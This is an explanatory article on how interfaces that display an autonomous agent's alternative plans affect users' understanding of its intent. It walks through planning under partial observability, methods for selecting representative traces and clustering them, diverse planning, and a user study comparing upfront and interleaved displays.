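# How users understand an autonomous agent's intent from displayed alternative plans

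## Plans, branches and what it means to understand an agent's intent

An autonomous agent is a robot or computer program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions. A person who supervises one usually wants to know what it is about to do, partly to decide when to take over. An interface can help by displaying the agent's plan before the agent acts. If the agent is uncertain about its surroundings, the interface can display several alternative plans, and researchers have tested whether this helps people understand the agent better.

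*Communicating Agent Intentions for Human-Agent Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Porteous, Lindsay and Charles, 2023) describes a simulated robot that has to build a wall on unsurveyed ground, as a stand-in for work in shipyards. The ground is a grid whose squares may hold rubble, which the robot can clear, or rock, which it has to drive around. In the test problem, the robot drives to square (3, 2) and checks for rock on (4, 2). If it finds none, it drives on and starts building at (5, 4) from the near side. If it finds rock, it turns back, goes round by the edge of the grid and starts the same wall from the far side, checking one square after another for rubble on the way.

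A video of either journey is accurate only if the ground conditions match those used to make it. Someone who has watched only the video of the short route and then sees the robot reverse at (3, 2) cannot tell whether it is taking a sensible detour or malfunctioning.

### The planning problem

Porteous and colleagues describe the robot's situation as a partially observable planning problem, P = ⟨F, A, M, I, G⟩. They build on *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2011), which uses the same five parts in a different order.

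- F is the set of fluents, statements about the world whose truth can change, such as "the robot is at (3, 2)" or "there is rubble on (4, 3)".
- A is the set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects. Clearing a square might require the robot to stand next to it, and the effect is that the rubble is gone.
- M is the sensor model, a set of pairs (C, L). Whenever condition C holds, the agent can observe whether L is true. If C is "the robot is at (1, 2)" and L is "there is rubble on (2, 2)", the robot finds out about the second square by arriving at the first. Each pair works as a sensing action, which changes what the agent knows and triggers by itself as soon as C holds.
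- I is the initial state: the facts the agent knows at the start, plus any constraints on the facts it does not know.
- G is the goal, the facts that must hold at the end. Here they include the finished wall.

Since the agent does not know every fluent at the start, it has to plan from a belief state, the set of all situations compatible with what it knows. If five squares may or may not hold rubble and everything else is certain, the belief state contains 2⁵ = 32 situations, and observing one of those squares rules out half of them.

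A solution to P is a branched plan, a tree in which some nodes are ordinary actions and others are observations. Each observation has a separate branch for each possible result, and every path through the tree ends at the goal. A plan trace is one path from start to finish. There may be fewer traces than possible worlds, because some unknowns matter only on some routes. For example, if (4, 2) is free of rock, the robot never learns whether there was rubble along the far side. In *Planning for Contingencies*, Pryor and Collins describe an agent that must fetch a package from one of two places using whichever of two cars is available. There are four combinations of place and car, but only three courses of action if one place is close enough to walk to.

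The optimistic plan is the trace the agent follows if every assumption holds. It comes from Bonet and Geffner's method for finding a plan quickly, which replaces each sensing action with two ordinary actions, one that assumes the unknown fluent is true and one that assumes it is false. A planner designed for a fully known world can then choose the sensor reading like any other step, and it tends to choose a convenient one. For the construction robot, this usually means assuming clear ground, since rubble requires an extra action. In this method, the agent executes the plan until an observation refutes an assumption, and then replans. Porteous and colleagues extended the method to work out both results of every sensing action in advance, which gives the whole tree. They still present the optimistic plan to users as the tree's backbone, arguing that it drives the planner's strategy and so represents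 what the system intends.

A decision point is any point at which the agent's course can divide. A breakpoint is a narrower concept, a moment in execution when an observation contradicts what the current trace assumed. If the robot is following an optimistic plan that assumes (4, 3) is clear, and it finds the square clear, it has passed a decision point but not a breakpoint. If it had been following a trace that assumed rubble there, finding the square clear would have been a breakpoint.

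### Contingencies and choices

The robot's plan may branch because the world can turn out in more than one way (a contingency) or because the robot has several acceptable methods for the same situation (a choice). On a screen, both appear as a fork with two arms.

Pryor and Collins's standard example of a contingency is the driving instruction "try taking Western Avenue, but if it's blocked use Ashland". Their planner, Cassandra, puts an explicit decision-step into the plan, with one rule for each state of the road. The driver must know whether Western is blocked before applying the rules, so Cassandra also schedules a trip to a junction from which the driver can see the road. The decision has to wait until execution because the information isn't available earlier. Despite its name, a decision-step leaves no room for preference, because the rule determines the route once the driver has seen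 the road.

The agent would have a choice if both roads were open and either would do. Similarly, a robot that meets rubble might be able to clear it or go round it, and observing the ground won't determine which is better. That depends on the resources each option requires, on preferences, and on circumstances the user never mentioned in the instructions.

The alternatives in Porteous and colleagues' interface are contingency plans that branch on sensor values. The planner chooses among the agent's own options before it outputs the tree, so the plans never branch on those options. In their test problem, the robot responds to rubble by clearing it. Even if the planner could have sent the robot around the rubble instead, the display would not show that detour.

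The user learns different things from the two kinds of alternative. From a contingency she learns a conditional rule (if there is rubble here, the robot will clear it), which lets her predict what the robot will do once she can see the ground. She cannot select that branch, because the state of the ground determines it. From a choice she learns what else the agent could do on the same ground, so it makes sense for her to object or state a preference. If an interface does not label its forks, users may confuse the two kinds. *An Interface for Communicating Branching Plans for Human-Agent Decision Making*, by the same team (Porteous, Lindsay and Charles), describes a demonstration version of the robot system in which a user picks a branch to watch a simulation of it. During execution, the robot follows whichever branch its sensors indicate. A user could easily mistake picking a branch to simulate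 for instructing the robot to follow it.

Displays of contingencies have two further limits. First, Porteous and colleagues attach no probabilities to sensor values or traces, so many traces with rubble and few without don't mean that the site is probably dirty. Second, a contingency is uncertain only relative to the planner's information. Pryor and Collins give the example of a drinks machine that fails intermittently, where a planner with information about the mechanism could predict the failures. Similarly, a foreman who walked the site that morning may know that half the displayed branches are already impossible.

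### What counts as the agent's intent

When the robot finds rock at (4, 2) and turns back, an observer who asks what it intends can get three correct answers. The first is its next action, which is to move to (2, 2). The second is its overall goal, which is to build the wall. The third is its reason for turning back, which is to reach the site another way because the rock blocks the short route.

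Philosophers have long found the word "intention" similarly ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins its entry on intention with three guises of the concept: intention for the future, the further intention with which someone acts, and acting intentionally. These apply only loosely to robots, but they show why "the user understood the agent's intent" is incomplete until someone specifies which question the user could answer.

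Roboticists have formalised some of these questions. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) collects three existing measures. Behaviour is legible if it reveals the agent's goal, meaning that P(g | τ̂) is high, where g is the agent's real goal and τ̂ is its behaviour so far. It is predictable if the observer can anticipate the rest, meaning that P(τ′ | τ̂, M) is high, where τ′ is the remaining behaviour and M is the observer's model of the agent. It is explicable if it is close to what the observer expected.

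A behaviour can have one of these properties and lack another. In Sreedharan and colleagues' example, a floor manager believes that an office robot is fetching either coffee or mail. The robot takes an odd path from which it can no longer reach the mail. Only coffee remains possible, so the path is legible even though the manager did not expect it. If the manager allows that the robot might be doing something else, such as emptying the bins, they learn much less from the same path. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore add a hypothesis that amounts to "I do not know how this robot works", under which every behaviour is equally likely. Surprising behaviour shifts belief toward this hypothesis. This fairly describes the person who has seen only the short route and then watches the construction robot reverse.

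Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, treat understanding as a distance between the robot's actual model, which covers its beliefs, goal and plan, and the user's model of the robot. At distance zero the user's expectations match the robot exactly. When the robot has one definite plan π and one definite set of beliefs and goals b, they compute the distance as

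H = −log Pᵤ(π | b) − log Pᵤ(b),

where Pᵤ is the probability that the user assigns. Suppose the robot's other beliefs are common knowledge, the user thinks four goals equally likely, and she would expect either of two routes equally if she knew the goal. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 1 + 2 = 3 bits. Learning the goal removes two of them, and she still does not know the route.

In their study, ten participants read a warehouse robot's planned actions one at a time and guessed its goal. When the robot stated its most informative actions first, 85% of guesses were right after about two statements. In one example, those statements were about the objects it would pick up, but its first move was to drive into the central corridor, so a participant could guess the goal correctly and still be wrong about the next action.

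The formula depends on Pᵤ, which the robot has to estimate, so a small computed distance is not evidence about a real person until someone tests that person. The formula also assumes that the robot has settled on one plan. If the robot's plan branches, the user's model has to match the whole tree. Even a user whose model matches it perfectly would not know in advance whether the robot will clear a given square, only that it will do so if it finds rubble there.

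### Ratings and prediction tests

Porteous and colleagues used three measures, which they collected at every breakpoint and again after the robot had finished.

| Measure | At a breakpoint | After execution | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informedness | Did you have enough information about the alternatives to anticipate the steps? | How well prepared were you? | Self-rating, 0 to 5 |
| Confidence | How sure are you of your answer? | How sure are you about the goal? | Self-rating, 0 to 5 |
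| Awareness of intent | What will the agent do next? | What was the agent's goal? | Multiple choice, percentage correct |

Users report their own informedness and confidence, so only awareness of intent can be checked against a correct answer. That measure covers the robot's next action and its goal. Nobody asked participants why the robot acted as it did, so the results cannot show whether they understood its reasons.

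Ratings may be a poor substitute for the test, although they are easier to collect and compare across systems. In the 2023 experiment, the group that felt best informed did not predict best. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify abstract time series. A heatmap marked the part of each series that the AI had supposedly used, and the researchers varied the heatmap's accuracy. Participants practised on 20 cases with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

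Participants' answers to five rating questions correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with how well they predicted (0.24 at most, averaged across conditions). With the two least accurate kinds of heatmap, prediction was close to chance, yet 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With fully accurate heatmaps, 59% agreed. The ratings in that condition tracked performance to some degree, but mainly among people who predicted well, so they were least informative about the people who had failed to understand.

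Baer and colleagues also found that correctly predicting an AI's output does not establish that someone knows the reason for it. Of the 23 participants who got at least 80% right with fully accurate heatmaps, 12 could name the AI's rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of them may have struggled to put an abstract pattern into words. The study tested a classifier and participants never saw alternative plans, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to planning agents. It still gives designers good grounds to test prediction directly and ask about reasons separately.

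### Agents without a tree

All of these definitions suit a planner that works out its branches in advance. Agents based on large language models usually have no explicit branched plan. In the common ReAct design, the model picks one action, sees the result and then picks another. Such an agent can write out a plan if asked, but Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plan to Action*, a study of coding agents, that a plan in the prompt is only advisory and the model chooses each action based on its current context. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, checked whether agents carried out the steps of their declared plans in order, allowing extra actions in between. On three of four benchmarks, agents did so in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the task, and on the fourth in 42% to 68%. They followed long plans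 least often. Users seem to notice that they lack a dependable forecast. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a usability study of commercial agents, found that people generally did not know what to expect when they sent a prompt. An alternative plan written by a language model is a proposal that the agent may depart from even when nothing unexpected happens, unlike a branch in the construction robot's tree, which fixes what the robot will do if the stated observation occurs.

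## Choosing a few traces to represent a branched plan

Even when a planner works out every branch in advance, the tree is usually too big to show users. If a robot has to check ten squares, and each may or may not hold rubble, its plan has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 traces. Porteous and colleagues therefore use an algorithm to pick a few traces from the complete tree. Users watch only those and the optimistic plan, and have to infer the rest.

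For example, suppose a robot has to drive over two squares and then build a wall. Square 1 may hold rubble, which the robot can clear. Square 2 may hold rock, which the robot has to go around by driving over squares 3, 4 and 5. M1 to M5 are moves onto the numbered squares, C1 clears square 1, and Build is the last action.

### Growing the tree

Bonet and Geffner explain that planning with incomplete information is hard because beliefs are harder to track than states, and a policy for every observation is harder to find than one sequence of actions. Their translation into a fully known problem avoids both difficulties. In the example, assuming rubble on square 1 would add C1 to the plan, so a planner looking for a short plan assumes that the square is clear. It treats the rock the same way, which produces the optimistic plan M1, M2, Build. The translation works only if the uncertainty takes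 certain forms, for instance that exactly one of several facts must be true.

Bonet and Geffner's planner replans only for the situation it actually encounters. Porteous and colleagues drew on *Computing Contingent Plans Using Online Replanning* (Komarnitsky and Shani, 2016) to generate branches for the other possible situations. The procedure is to follow the plan until the next observation, create a branch for each possible result, and continue the same way in every branch. *Computing Contingent Plan Graphs using Online Planning* (Maliah, Komarnitski and Shani) also describes this procedure.

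In the example, the planner has to run four times. Its first plan assumes that square 1 is clear, so the rubble branch needs a new plan. The planner returns C1, M1, M2, Build, which also assumes that there is no rock. Both plans then need a replacement for the case where the robot does find rock, so the finished tree has four traces.

| Trace | Square 1 | Square 2 | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | clear | no rock | M1, M2, Build |
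| B | rubble | no rock | C1, M1, M2, Build |
| C | clear | rock | M1, M3, M4, M5, Build |
| D | rubble | rock | C1, M1, M3, M4, M5, Build |

Komarnitsky and Shani note that a tree's size can be exponential in the number of state variables. They store it more compactly as a directed graph, which could hold the shared ending of C and D once. This saves memory and computation, but the graph contains as many traces as the tree, so the plan is no quicker to watch. For very large problems, Porteous and colleagues suggest capping the number of branching points, though they did not try this. The selected traces would then leave out everything beyond the cap.

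### Comparing and grouping the traces

The next step is to measure how much any two traces differ. Porteous and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Turning A into C takes three edits: replace M2 with M3, then insert M4 and M5. A program finds the minimum by working through the two sequences from the start. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first i actions of one trace and the first j actions of the other, then

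d(i, j) = min{ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if action i of the first trace is the same as action j of the second, and 1 if it is not. The starting values are d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. For the four traces the distances are as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

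Porteous and colleagues count only actions towards the distance, leaving out the sensor readings because some of them make no difference to what the agent does. In one of their sample plans, the robot checks a square for rubble and then builds the same piece of wall whatever it finds.

They then sort the traces into k groups using k-medoids. Each group has a medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others, and the algorithm looks for the k medoids that minimise the total distance from each trace to its nearest medoid. A medoid is always one of the original traces, so the agent could carry it out. This is useful because action sequences can't be sensibly averaged. With k = 2, the best groups are {A, B} and {C, D}, and the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If A and B were the medoids, C and D would each be 3 away and the sum would be 6.

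Sohrabi, Riabov and colleagues (2016), in *Finding Diverse High-Quality Plans for Hypothesis Generation*, had used a similar approach for plans that explain a system's behaviour. Their planner finds the k highest-quality plans, clusters them and returns one representative of each cluster.

### Choosing the number of groups

To suggest a value for k, Porteous and colleagues compute the average silhouette score, which compares how close each trace is to its own group and to the nearest other one. Let a(i) be the average distance from trace i to the other members of its group, and b(i) its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The silhouette of trace i is

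s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{a(i), b(i)}.

A score near 1 means the trace fits its group well, a score near 0 means it lies on the border, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. By convention, a trace alone in its group scores 0.

With k = 2, trace A is 1 away from B, the other trace in its cluster, so a(A) = 1. Its average distance to C and D is (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, so its silhouette is (3.5 − 1)/3.5 ≈ 0.71. The other three traces have the same values, so the average silhouette is also about 0.71.

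With k = 3, one of the pairs has to split, for example into the groups {A, B}, {C} and {D}. For A, the nearest other group is {C}, at distance 3, which gives (3 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. B gets the same score because it is 3 away from D. C and D are alone in their groups, so they score 0 by convention. The average is (0.67 + 0.67 + 0 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.33, so the method recommends two groups. Much of the drop comes from the convention, which would give every trace a score of 0 with k = 4. In a small tree, the score therefore counts against showing traces individually, even if a user could easily watch all four.

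The silhouette can't assess k = 1, because there is no other group to compare with, so Porteous and colleagues first run a separate test of whether the traces need more than one group. They treat the k with the best average silhouette as a default. They think k should also depend on the application and on how serious an inappropriate action would be, and they did not apply the scores directly in their user study.

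### What the selected traces can hide

With k = 2, the algorithm picks one trace from each group, and in a group of two both members are equally central. The pairs (A, C), (A, D), (B, C), and (B, D) all give the minimum sum of 2, so the choice depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

The four pairs look quite different to a user. In A and C the robot never clears anything, while in B and D it clears rubble every time. A and D suggest that it clears square 1 when it is about to take the detour, and B and C suggest that it does so only on the short route. Users also see the optimistic plan, A. If the medoids are B and C or B and D, users therefore see three different traces, and any three of the four are enough to work out how the rubble and the rock each affect the plan. But if A is itself one of the medoids, users see only two different traces and cannot separate the two effects.

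Exact ties are probably rarer in large groups, but a medoid is still a typical member of its group. If the robot works next to a fuel line in only one of twenty traces, the medoid will probably be one of the other nineteen.

Edit distance also gives every action the same weight. Porteous and colleagues treat each ground action (an action with its location filled in) as a separate word, so clearing square 1 is as different from clearing square 2 as it is from building a wall. Even if clearing square 1 were dangerous because a gas pipe ran under it, B would still be one edit away from A, just as it would be if the robot made one extra harmless move.

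A designer could fix this by giving more weight to edits that involve C1. If each has a weight of 5, the distances AB and CD rise to 5, AC and BD stay at 3, and AD and BC rise to 8. The best two groups are now {A, C} and {B, D}, with an average silhouette of (6.5 − 3)/6.5 ≈ 0.54. The old groups would average (5.5 − 5)/5.5 ≈ 0.09. The new groups differ in whether the robot clears the dangerous square, so any pair of medoids includes a trace in which it does.

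The grouping switches once the weight passes 3 because the detour covers three squares. If the detour covered ten squares, the weight would have to pass 10. Unweighted edit distance counts steps, so a long, uneventful drive can outweigh any single action, however serious. A designer who wants a dangerous action to count for more has to decide how many squares of driving it is worth.

Another problem is that the traces have no probabilities attached, and the number of traces in one part of a tree depends on how many observations the robot makes there. Suppose the short route has two squares that may hold rubble and the detour has five. The tree then has 4 short traces and 32 long ones. If rock forces the robot to take the detour one time in ten, the detour accounts for 89% of the traces but only 10% of the executions. Since k-medoids sums distances over traces, a larger k will tend to add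 more variations on the detour.

Weighting the traces by probability would correct this if the designer knew the probabilities. But it would also tend to drop rare branches from the display, and a supervisor may need to see some of those more than the common ones.

### Diverse planning

A larger literature on diverse planning covers how to find several distinct plans for one problem. Most of it treats the plans as options for the user to choose from rather than as contingencies, so a good set is one that probably contains a plan she likes. A user who wants to predict a robot needs a set she can learn the robot's rules from, and a method that is good at providing options may be bad at producing such a set.

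Porteous and colleagues justify Levenshtein distance partly by saying that *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics* (Coman and Muñoz-Avila, 2011) showed that the same measure finds diverse plans. The 2011 study actually used a simpler measure, the number of actions that appear in one plan but not the other, so it supports Levenshtein distance only by analogy. The simpler measure gives a distance of 4 between A and C, while the Levenshtein distance is 3. It also ignores order, so clearing a square before building counts the same as clearing it afterwards.

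Coman and Muñoz-Avila call this a quantitative distance because it needs no knowledge of the domain. They found that a planner set to maximise it tended to add needless actions to its plans. For example, each extra trip a truck makes back and forth between two places increases the plan's distance from every other plan. Porteous and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting from existing traces.

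A qualitative distance uses some knowledge of what the actions mean. For the strategy game Wargus, Coman and Muñoz-Avila set the distance to 1 if two plans attacked with different types of unit and to 0 otherwise. They generated three sets of four plans for each of five scenarios, ran them in the game and compared the scores. On average, a set produced 3.2 different scores with the qualitative distance, 2.3 with the quantitative one and 1.1 with a planner that made some random choices. This improvement took only one well-chosen fact about the domain. However, the comparison favored the qualitative distance because the game deducts different amounts for losing different units, and varied scores don't prove that a person would see the plans as different.

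Plans can also differ in the states they pass through or in their causal links, which record that one action produces a fact another action needs. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) defines distances based on actions, states and causal links. In one of its examples, two plans with no actions in common have the maximum action distance of 1, but their state distance is 0.72 or 0.5, depending on how one handles their unequal lengths. This difference could matter for an animated display, where the viewer mostly watches the state of the world change.

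Nguyen and colleagues then look for k plans in which every pair is at least a distance d apart. In the construction example, with k = 2 and the largest possible d, this would select either A and D or B and C. The plans in each pair are 4 apart, but the rubble and the rock vary together, so a viewer can't tell which of them caused the detour. A and B, which are only 1 apart, show exactly what the rubble changes. Distant traces give a better idea of the range of possible behaviour than close ones, but they make it harder to isolate a cause.

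If the planner knows something about the user's preferences, Nguyen and colleagues can do without distances altogether. Suppose she cares about time and cost but the planner doesn't know in what proportion. The value of plan p is

V(p, w) = w × time(p) + (1 − w) × cost(p),

where lower is better and w is her unknown weight on time. If h(w) is the probability density of w, a set of plans P scores

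ICP(P) = ∫₀¹ h(w) · min over p in P of V(p, w) dw,

which is the expected value of the best plan in the set. ICP stands for Integrated Convex Preference. In their example there are seven plans, but only three are best for any value of w, with times and costs of (4, 25), (7, 15) and (12, 5). If all weights are equally likely, the cheapest of these is best 67% of the time, the fastest 23%, and the middle one 10%. This is a principled way of choosing options. It has no direct equivalent for contingencies, because the robot will take the detour if there is rock, whatever the user thinks of the delay.

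*Reshaping Diverse Planning* (Katz and Sohrabi, 2020) classifies problems by whether the planner must bound or optimise the quality of the plans, their diversity, or both. Its planner repeatedly finds a plan and changes the problem to forbid that plan and its reorderings, then picks a varied subset of the plans found. When asked for five plans, it succeeded on 1,143 of 1,276 benchmark problems, compared with 615 for the best competitor. *Bounding Quality in Diverse Planning* (Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea, 2022) presents further planners that keep quality within a bound.

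A limit on the number of actions makes sense if the user is choosing a plan, since she would have little use for a wasteful one. But in the construction example, a limit of four actions would remove traces C and D, which show the only things the robot can do when there is rock. To avoid this, a designer would have to compare each trace with the best possible plan for the same ground conditions.

More recent work tries to define the differences between plans in terms that mean something to the user. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) argued that measures based only on a plan's structure can miss why two plans differ. In *Behaviour Planning* (2024), from the same group, the designer names the features that matter. Each feature is one dimension of a grid, and each cell is a behaviour. The diversity of a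 set of plans is the number of cells it covers. To increase it, the planner finds a plan, forbids that plan's cell and searches again. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) extended the method to problems that exist only as a simulator.

For the construction robot, the features could be the route (short or detour) and whether the robot clears any rubble. These features give four cells, and each of the four traces falls in a different one. The designer can see that a display of two traces leaves out half of the behaviours, which they could not tell from a silhouette of 0.71. The 36 traces of the larger tree would also reduce to four cells.

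But the quality of the result depends on the features. In *From Stories to Cities to Games*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2026) applied the method to versions of the Aladdin story that differ in who marries whom, to land-use plans for the town of St Andrews that differ in sustainability and land-use diversity, and to ways of winning a Super Mario level by killing enemies or avoiding them. They acted as the domain experts themselves, so the cases do not show whether writers, town planners or players would have named the same features.

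### Which differences matter to users

The best recent evidence on what people pick out when they compare plans is in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026). They gave 20 people descriptions of four planning problems, each with its optimal plan. They then added a constraint that made the plan longer or the problem unsolvable, and asked participants to explain why. Two questions per problem produced 160 explanations.

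In one problem, a driver has to deliver meat to a butcher and cereal to a grocer. The optimal plan uses a refrigerated truck, which visits the grocer first. Without refrigeration the meat spoils after 21 minutes, so an unrefrigerated truck has to go to the butcher first, which takes longer overall. Participants mostly mentioned the longer drive, the lack of refrigeration and the time limit.

Edit distance would be a poor measure in this case. If every action includes the truck's name, the two plans share no actions, so their edit distance is the maximum. It would be just as large if the driver followed the same route in a second, identical refrigerated truck, a difference hardly anyone would care about.

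Krarup and colleagues classed 123 of the explanations as causal and 37 as descriptive, such as those saying that one plan has more steps. They also looked for abstractions, meaning details that one could remove from the problem, such as the time limit on the meat. They found 265 abstractions across 151 explanations, including 114 preconditions of actions and 101 durations. Only one concerned the order of actions, although the choice of problems may have influenced this. They estimated that 80.7% of the content of the explanations came from outside the plans, such as from the problem description or the participant's own reasoning.

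Participants were sometimes wrong about what caused the difference in quality. When Krarup and colleagues removed each detail and solved the problem again, 60% of the 265 abstractions eliminated the difference, but 48 had no effect on it. For example, several people blamed a satellite's slower plan on the time needed to switch on a second instrument, which the satellite could do while doing other things. So a designer can't simply ask users which differences matter and build the display around their answers.

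These results bear only indirectly on how to select traces, because the participants explained why one plan was worse than another and did not judge how similar plans were. The questions began with "Explain why", which invites causes, so the high share of causal explanations is not surprising. With 20 participants, the exact percentages are uncertain.

Even so, the study suggests that people compare plans largely by asking which condition made the difference. A branched plan contains that information because each fork includes the observation that determines which branch to follow. Porteous and colleagues leave out these observations when they compute distances. Their animations show the robot finding rubble, but their selection method doesn't ensure that the user also sees a matching trace without rubble.

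A designer could instead select traces that each depart from the optimistic plan because of a single observation, and label each trace with that observation. In the example, these would be B ("rubble on square 1") and C ("rock on square 2"), shown next to A. If the optimistic route has n observations, this gives n alternatives instead of up to 2ⁿ traces. It would work less well if the observations interact. For instance, if clearing the rubble used up the fuel for the detour, users could not work out D from the other three traces. Porteous and colleagues did not test such a set. They also did not ask people to sort traces into groups, which would be a simple way to check whether the clusters match what users see.

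## Showing alternatives before execution or at breakpoints

A designer who has a few representative traces must also decide when to show them to users. An upfront display shows all the traces before the agent starts, while an interleaved display shows a few at the start and a few new ones at each breakpoint. Porteous and colleagues see a use for the upfront display when the work is dangerous, since the user may need to understand the whole plan before anything moves. They see a use for the interleaved display when the robot works slowly, since there is time to stop and show more traces. Their 2023 experiment compared both displays with a baseline that showed no alternatives. They expected people to be best at predicting the robot with the interleaved display.

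### The display

The interface combines a drawing of the whole tree with animations of single traces. The plan starts in the centre of the drawing and branches outwards in a radial layout, so branches that reach further from the centre represent longer executions. The lines leaving an observation are labelled "true" and "false". A bold border marks the actions that achieve part of the goal, such as building a piece of wall. Coloured lines mark the representative traces, and pop-up notes describe each node in more detail.

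The tree for the test problem has hundreds of nodes. Porteous and colleagues include it to give an impression of how many ways the job could go, and do not expect anyone to learn particular traces from it. They adapted the layout from tools that draw a planner's search space. Each fork in those drawings is a choice open to the planner, so someone familiar with the tools could mistake the contingencies in this tree for choices.

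The user watches a trace as a 3D animation in two synchronised views, one from above and one at an angle. A timeline below the views has an icon for each action. The icons are grey for actions still to come, yellow for the current one and green for those already shown.

Simulations and the real execution use the same animations, so users need a way to tell a possible future from the present. Simulated actions appear as a turquoise wireframe and real ones in solid grey.

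Porteous and colleagues built their demonstration version for desktop screens and virtual reality headsets. Users can zoom and pan around the tree, and pause an animation or rewind it to an earlier action. The experiment did not test these functions; participants read a briefing and then watched videos in an online questionnaire.

### The experiment

Porteous and colleagues recruited 24 native English speakers and randomly assigned them to three groups. Everyone watched the robot work on the same planning problem, which had four breakpoints. In each group, the robot followed its optimistic plan until an observation contradicted it. Participants then watched a simulation of a new optimistic plan from the robot's current position before the robot continued.

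The baseline group saw nothing else. The other two groups also saw the radial tree and ten alternative traces, but at different times.

| Group | Simulations before the start | Simulations at each breakpoint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 optimistic plan | 1 optimistic plan | 5 |
| Upfront | 10 alternatives, 1 optimistic plan | 1 optimistic plan | 15 |
| Interleaved | 2 alternatives, 1 optimistic plan | 2 alternatives, 1 optimistic plan | 15 |

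Porteous and colleagues deliberately showed both groups the same total number of traces. The recommended number of traces, based on silhouette scores, differed between breakpoints. Varying the number would have made the groups hard to compare, so they used the most common recommendation, two, every time. Two traces at the start and two at each of four breakpoints make ten, so they showed the upfront group ten at once. A different number might have made a better upfront display.

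The groups saw the same total number of traces, but the upfront group probably spent longer watching them. An upfront trace covers the whole job, while a trace shown at the last breakpoint covers only the remaining work. The upfront group also did nearly all of its viewing before the robot moved.

At each breakpoint and after execution, participants rated how informed and confident they felt and answered the multiple-choice question about the robot's intent. Porteous and colleagues predicted that the upfront group would feel well informed and confident at first but might lose confidence once the robot departed from the plans they had seen. They predicted that the interleaved group would choose the right action or goal most often but might feel less informed and less confident.

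### Results

| Measure | Upfront | Interleaved | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informedness at breakpoints (0 to 5) | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Confidence at breakpoints (0 to 5) | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Correct next action | 61.1% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| Informedness after execution (0 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.25 | 3.1 |
| Confidence after execution (0 to 5) | 4.0 | 2.75 | 3.1 |
| Correct goal | 66.7% | 75.0% | 60.0% |

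The upfront group gave the highest ratings on every scale but predicted the next action no better than the baseline group, which had seen no alternatives. Porteous and colleagues conclude that showing representative traces increases users' understanding of the agent's intentions. For predicting the next action, their results support this only when users see the traces in stages.

The averages conceal large changes from one breakpoint to the next.

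| Measure | Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct next action | Upfront | 66.7% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| | Interleaved | 62.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| | Baseline | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Confidence | Upfront | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| | Interleaved | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| | Baseline | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Informedness | Upfront | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
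| | Interleaved | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| | Baseline | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

In the interleaved group, confidence fell from 2.8 to 2.1 while accuracy rose from 62.5% to 87.5%. In the upfront group, confidence was still 3.9 at the third breakpoint, where only a third of the answers were right. The upfront group was more confident at the last breakpoint than at the first, so the predicted loss of confidence did not occur.

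### Why early traces might stop helping

Porteous and colleagues attribute the accuracy results to traces going out of date. Each observation resolves one unknown and rules out part of the tree. Traces shown at a breakpoint come from the remaining part and begin at the robot's current position, so all of them are still possible. The upfront traces come from the whole original tree, and the robot's observations rule out more and more of them.

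In the four-trace example from the previous section, if the robot finds rubble on square 1, traces A and C can no longer happen, because both assume that the square is clear. With ten traces and four breakpoints, suppose that half of the traces match each of the four observations that contradicted the optimistic plan, and that these splits are independent. Five traces would still match events after the first breakpoint, two or three after the second, about one after the third, and quite possibly none after the fourth.

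A trace that can no longer happen may still be informative. Someone who has watched the robot clear rubble from one square can guess that it will do the same on another. The account therefore explains why the upfront traces would become less useful over time, but not why they would do harm.

This makes the third breakpoint hard to explain. The upfront group scored 33.3% there and the baseline group 60.0%, although both had been following the robot's optimistic plans from one breakpoint to the next. If the old traces had merely stopped helping, the upfront group should have dropped to about the baseline group's score. For it to drop further, the traces would have had to mislead people, perhaps into expecting a course that the robot could no longer take. This is possible, but the experiment provides no direct evidence of it.

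The recovery at the fourth breakpoint also fits this account poorly, because the upfront group's accuracy returned to 66.7% even though its traces were more out of date by then. The question may have been easier, since the baseline group also had its best score there. If baseline scores are used as a rough guide to difficulty, the upfront group was 17 and 18 points ahead of the baseline at the first two breakpoints and 27 and 13 points behind at the last two. The account predicts a shift in this direction, although the gap does not keep widening.

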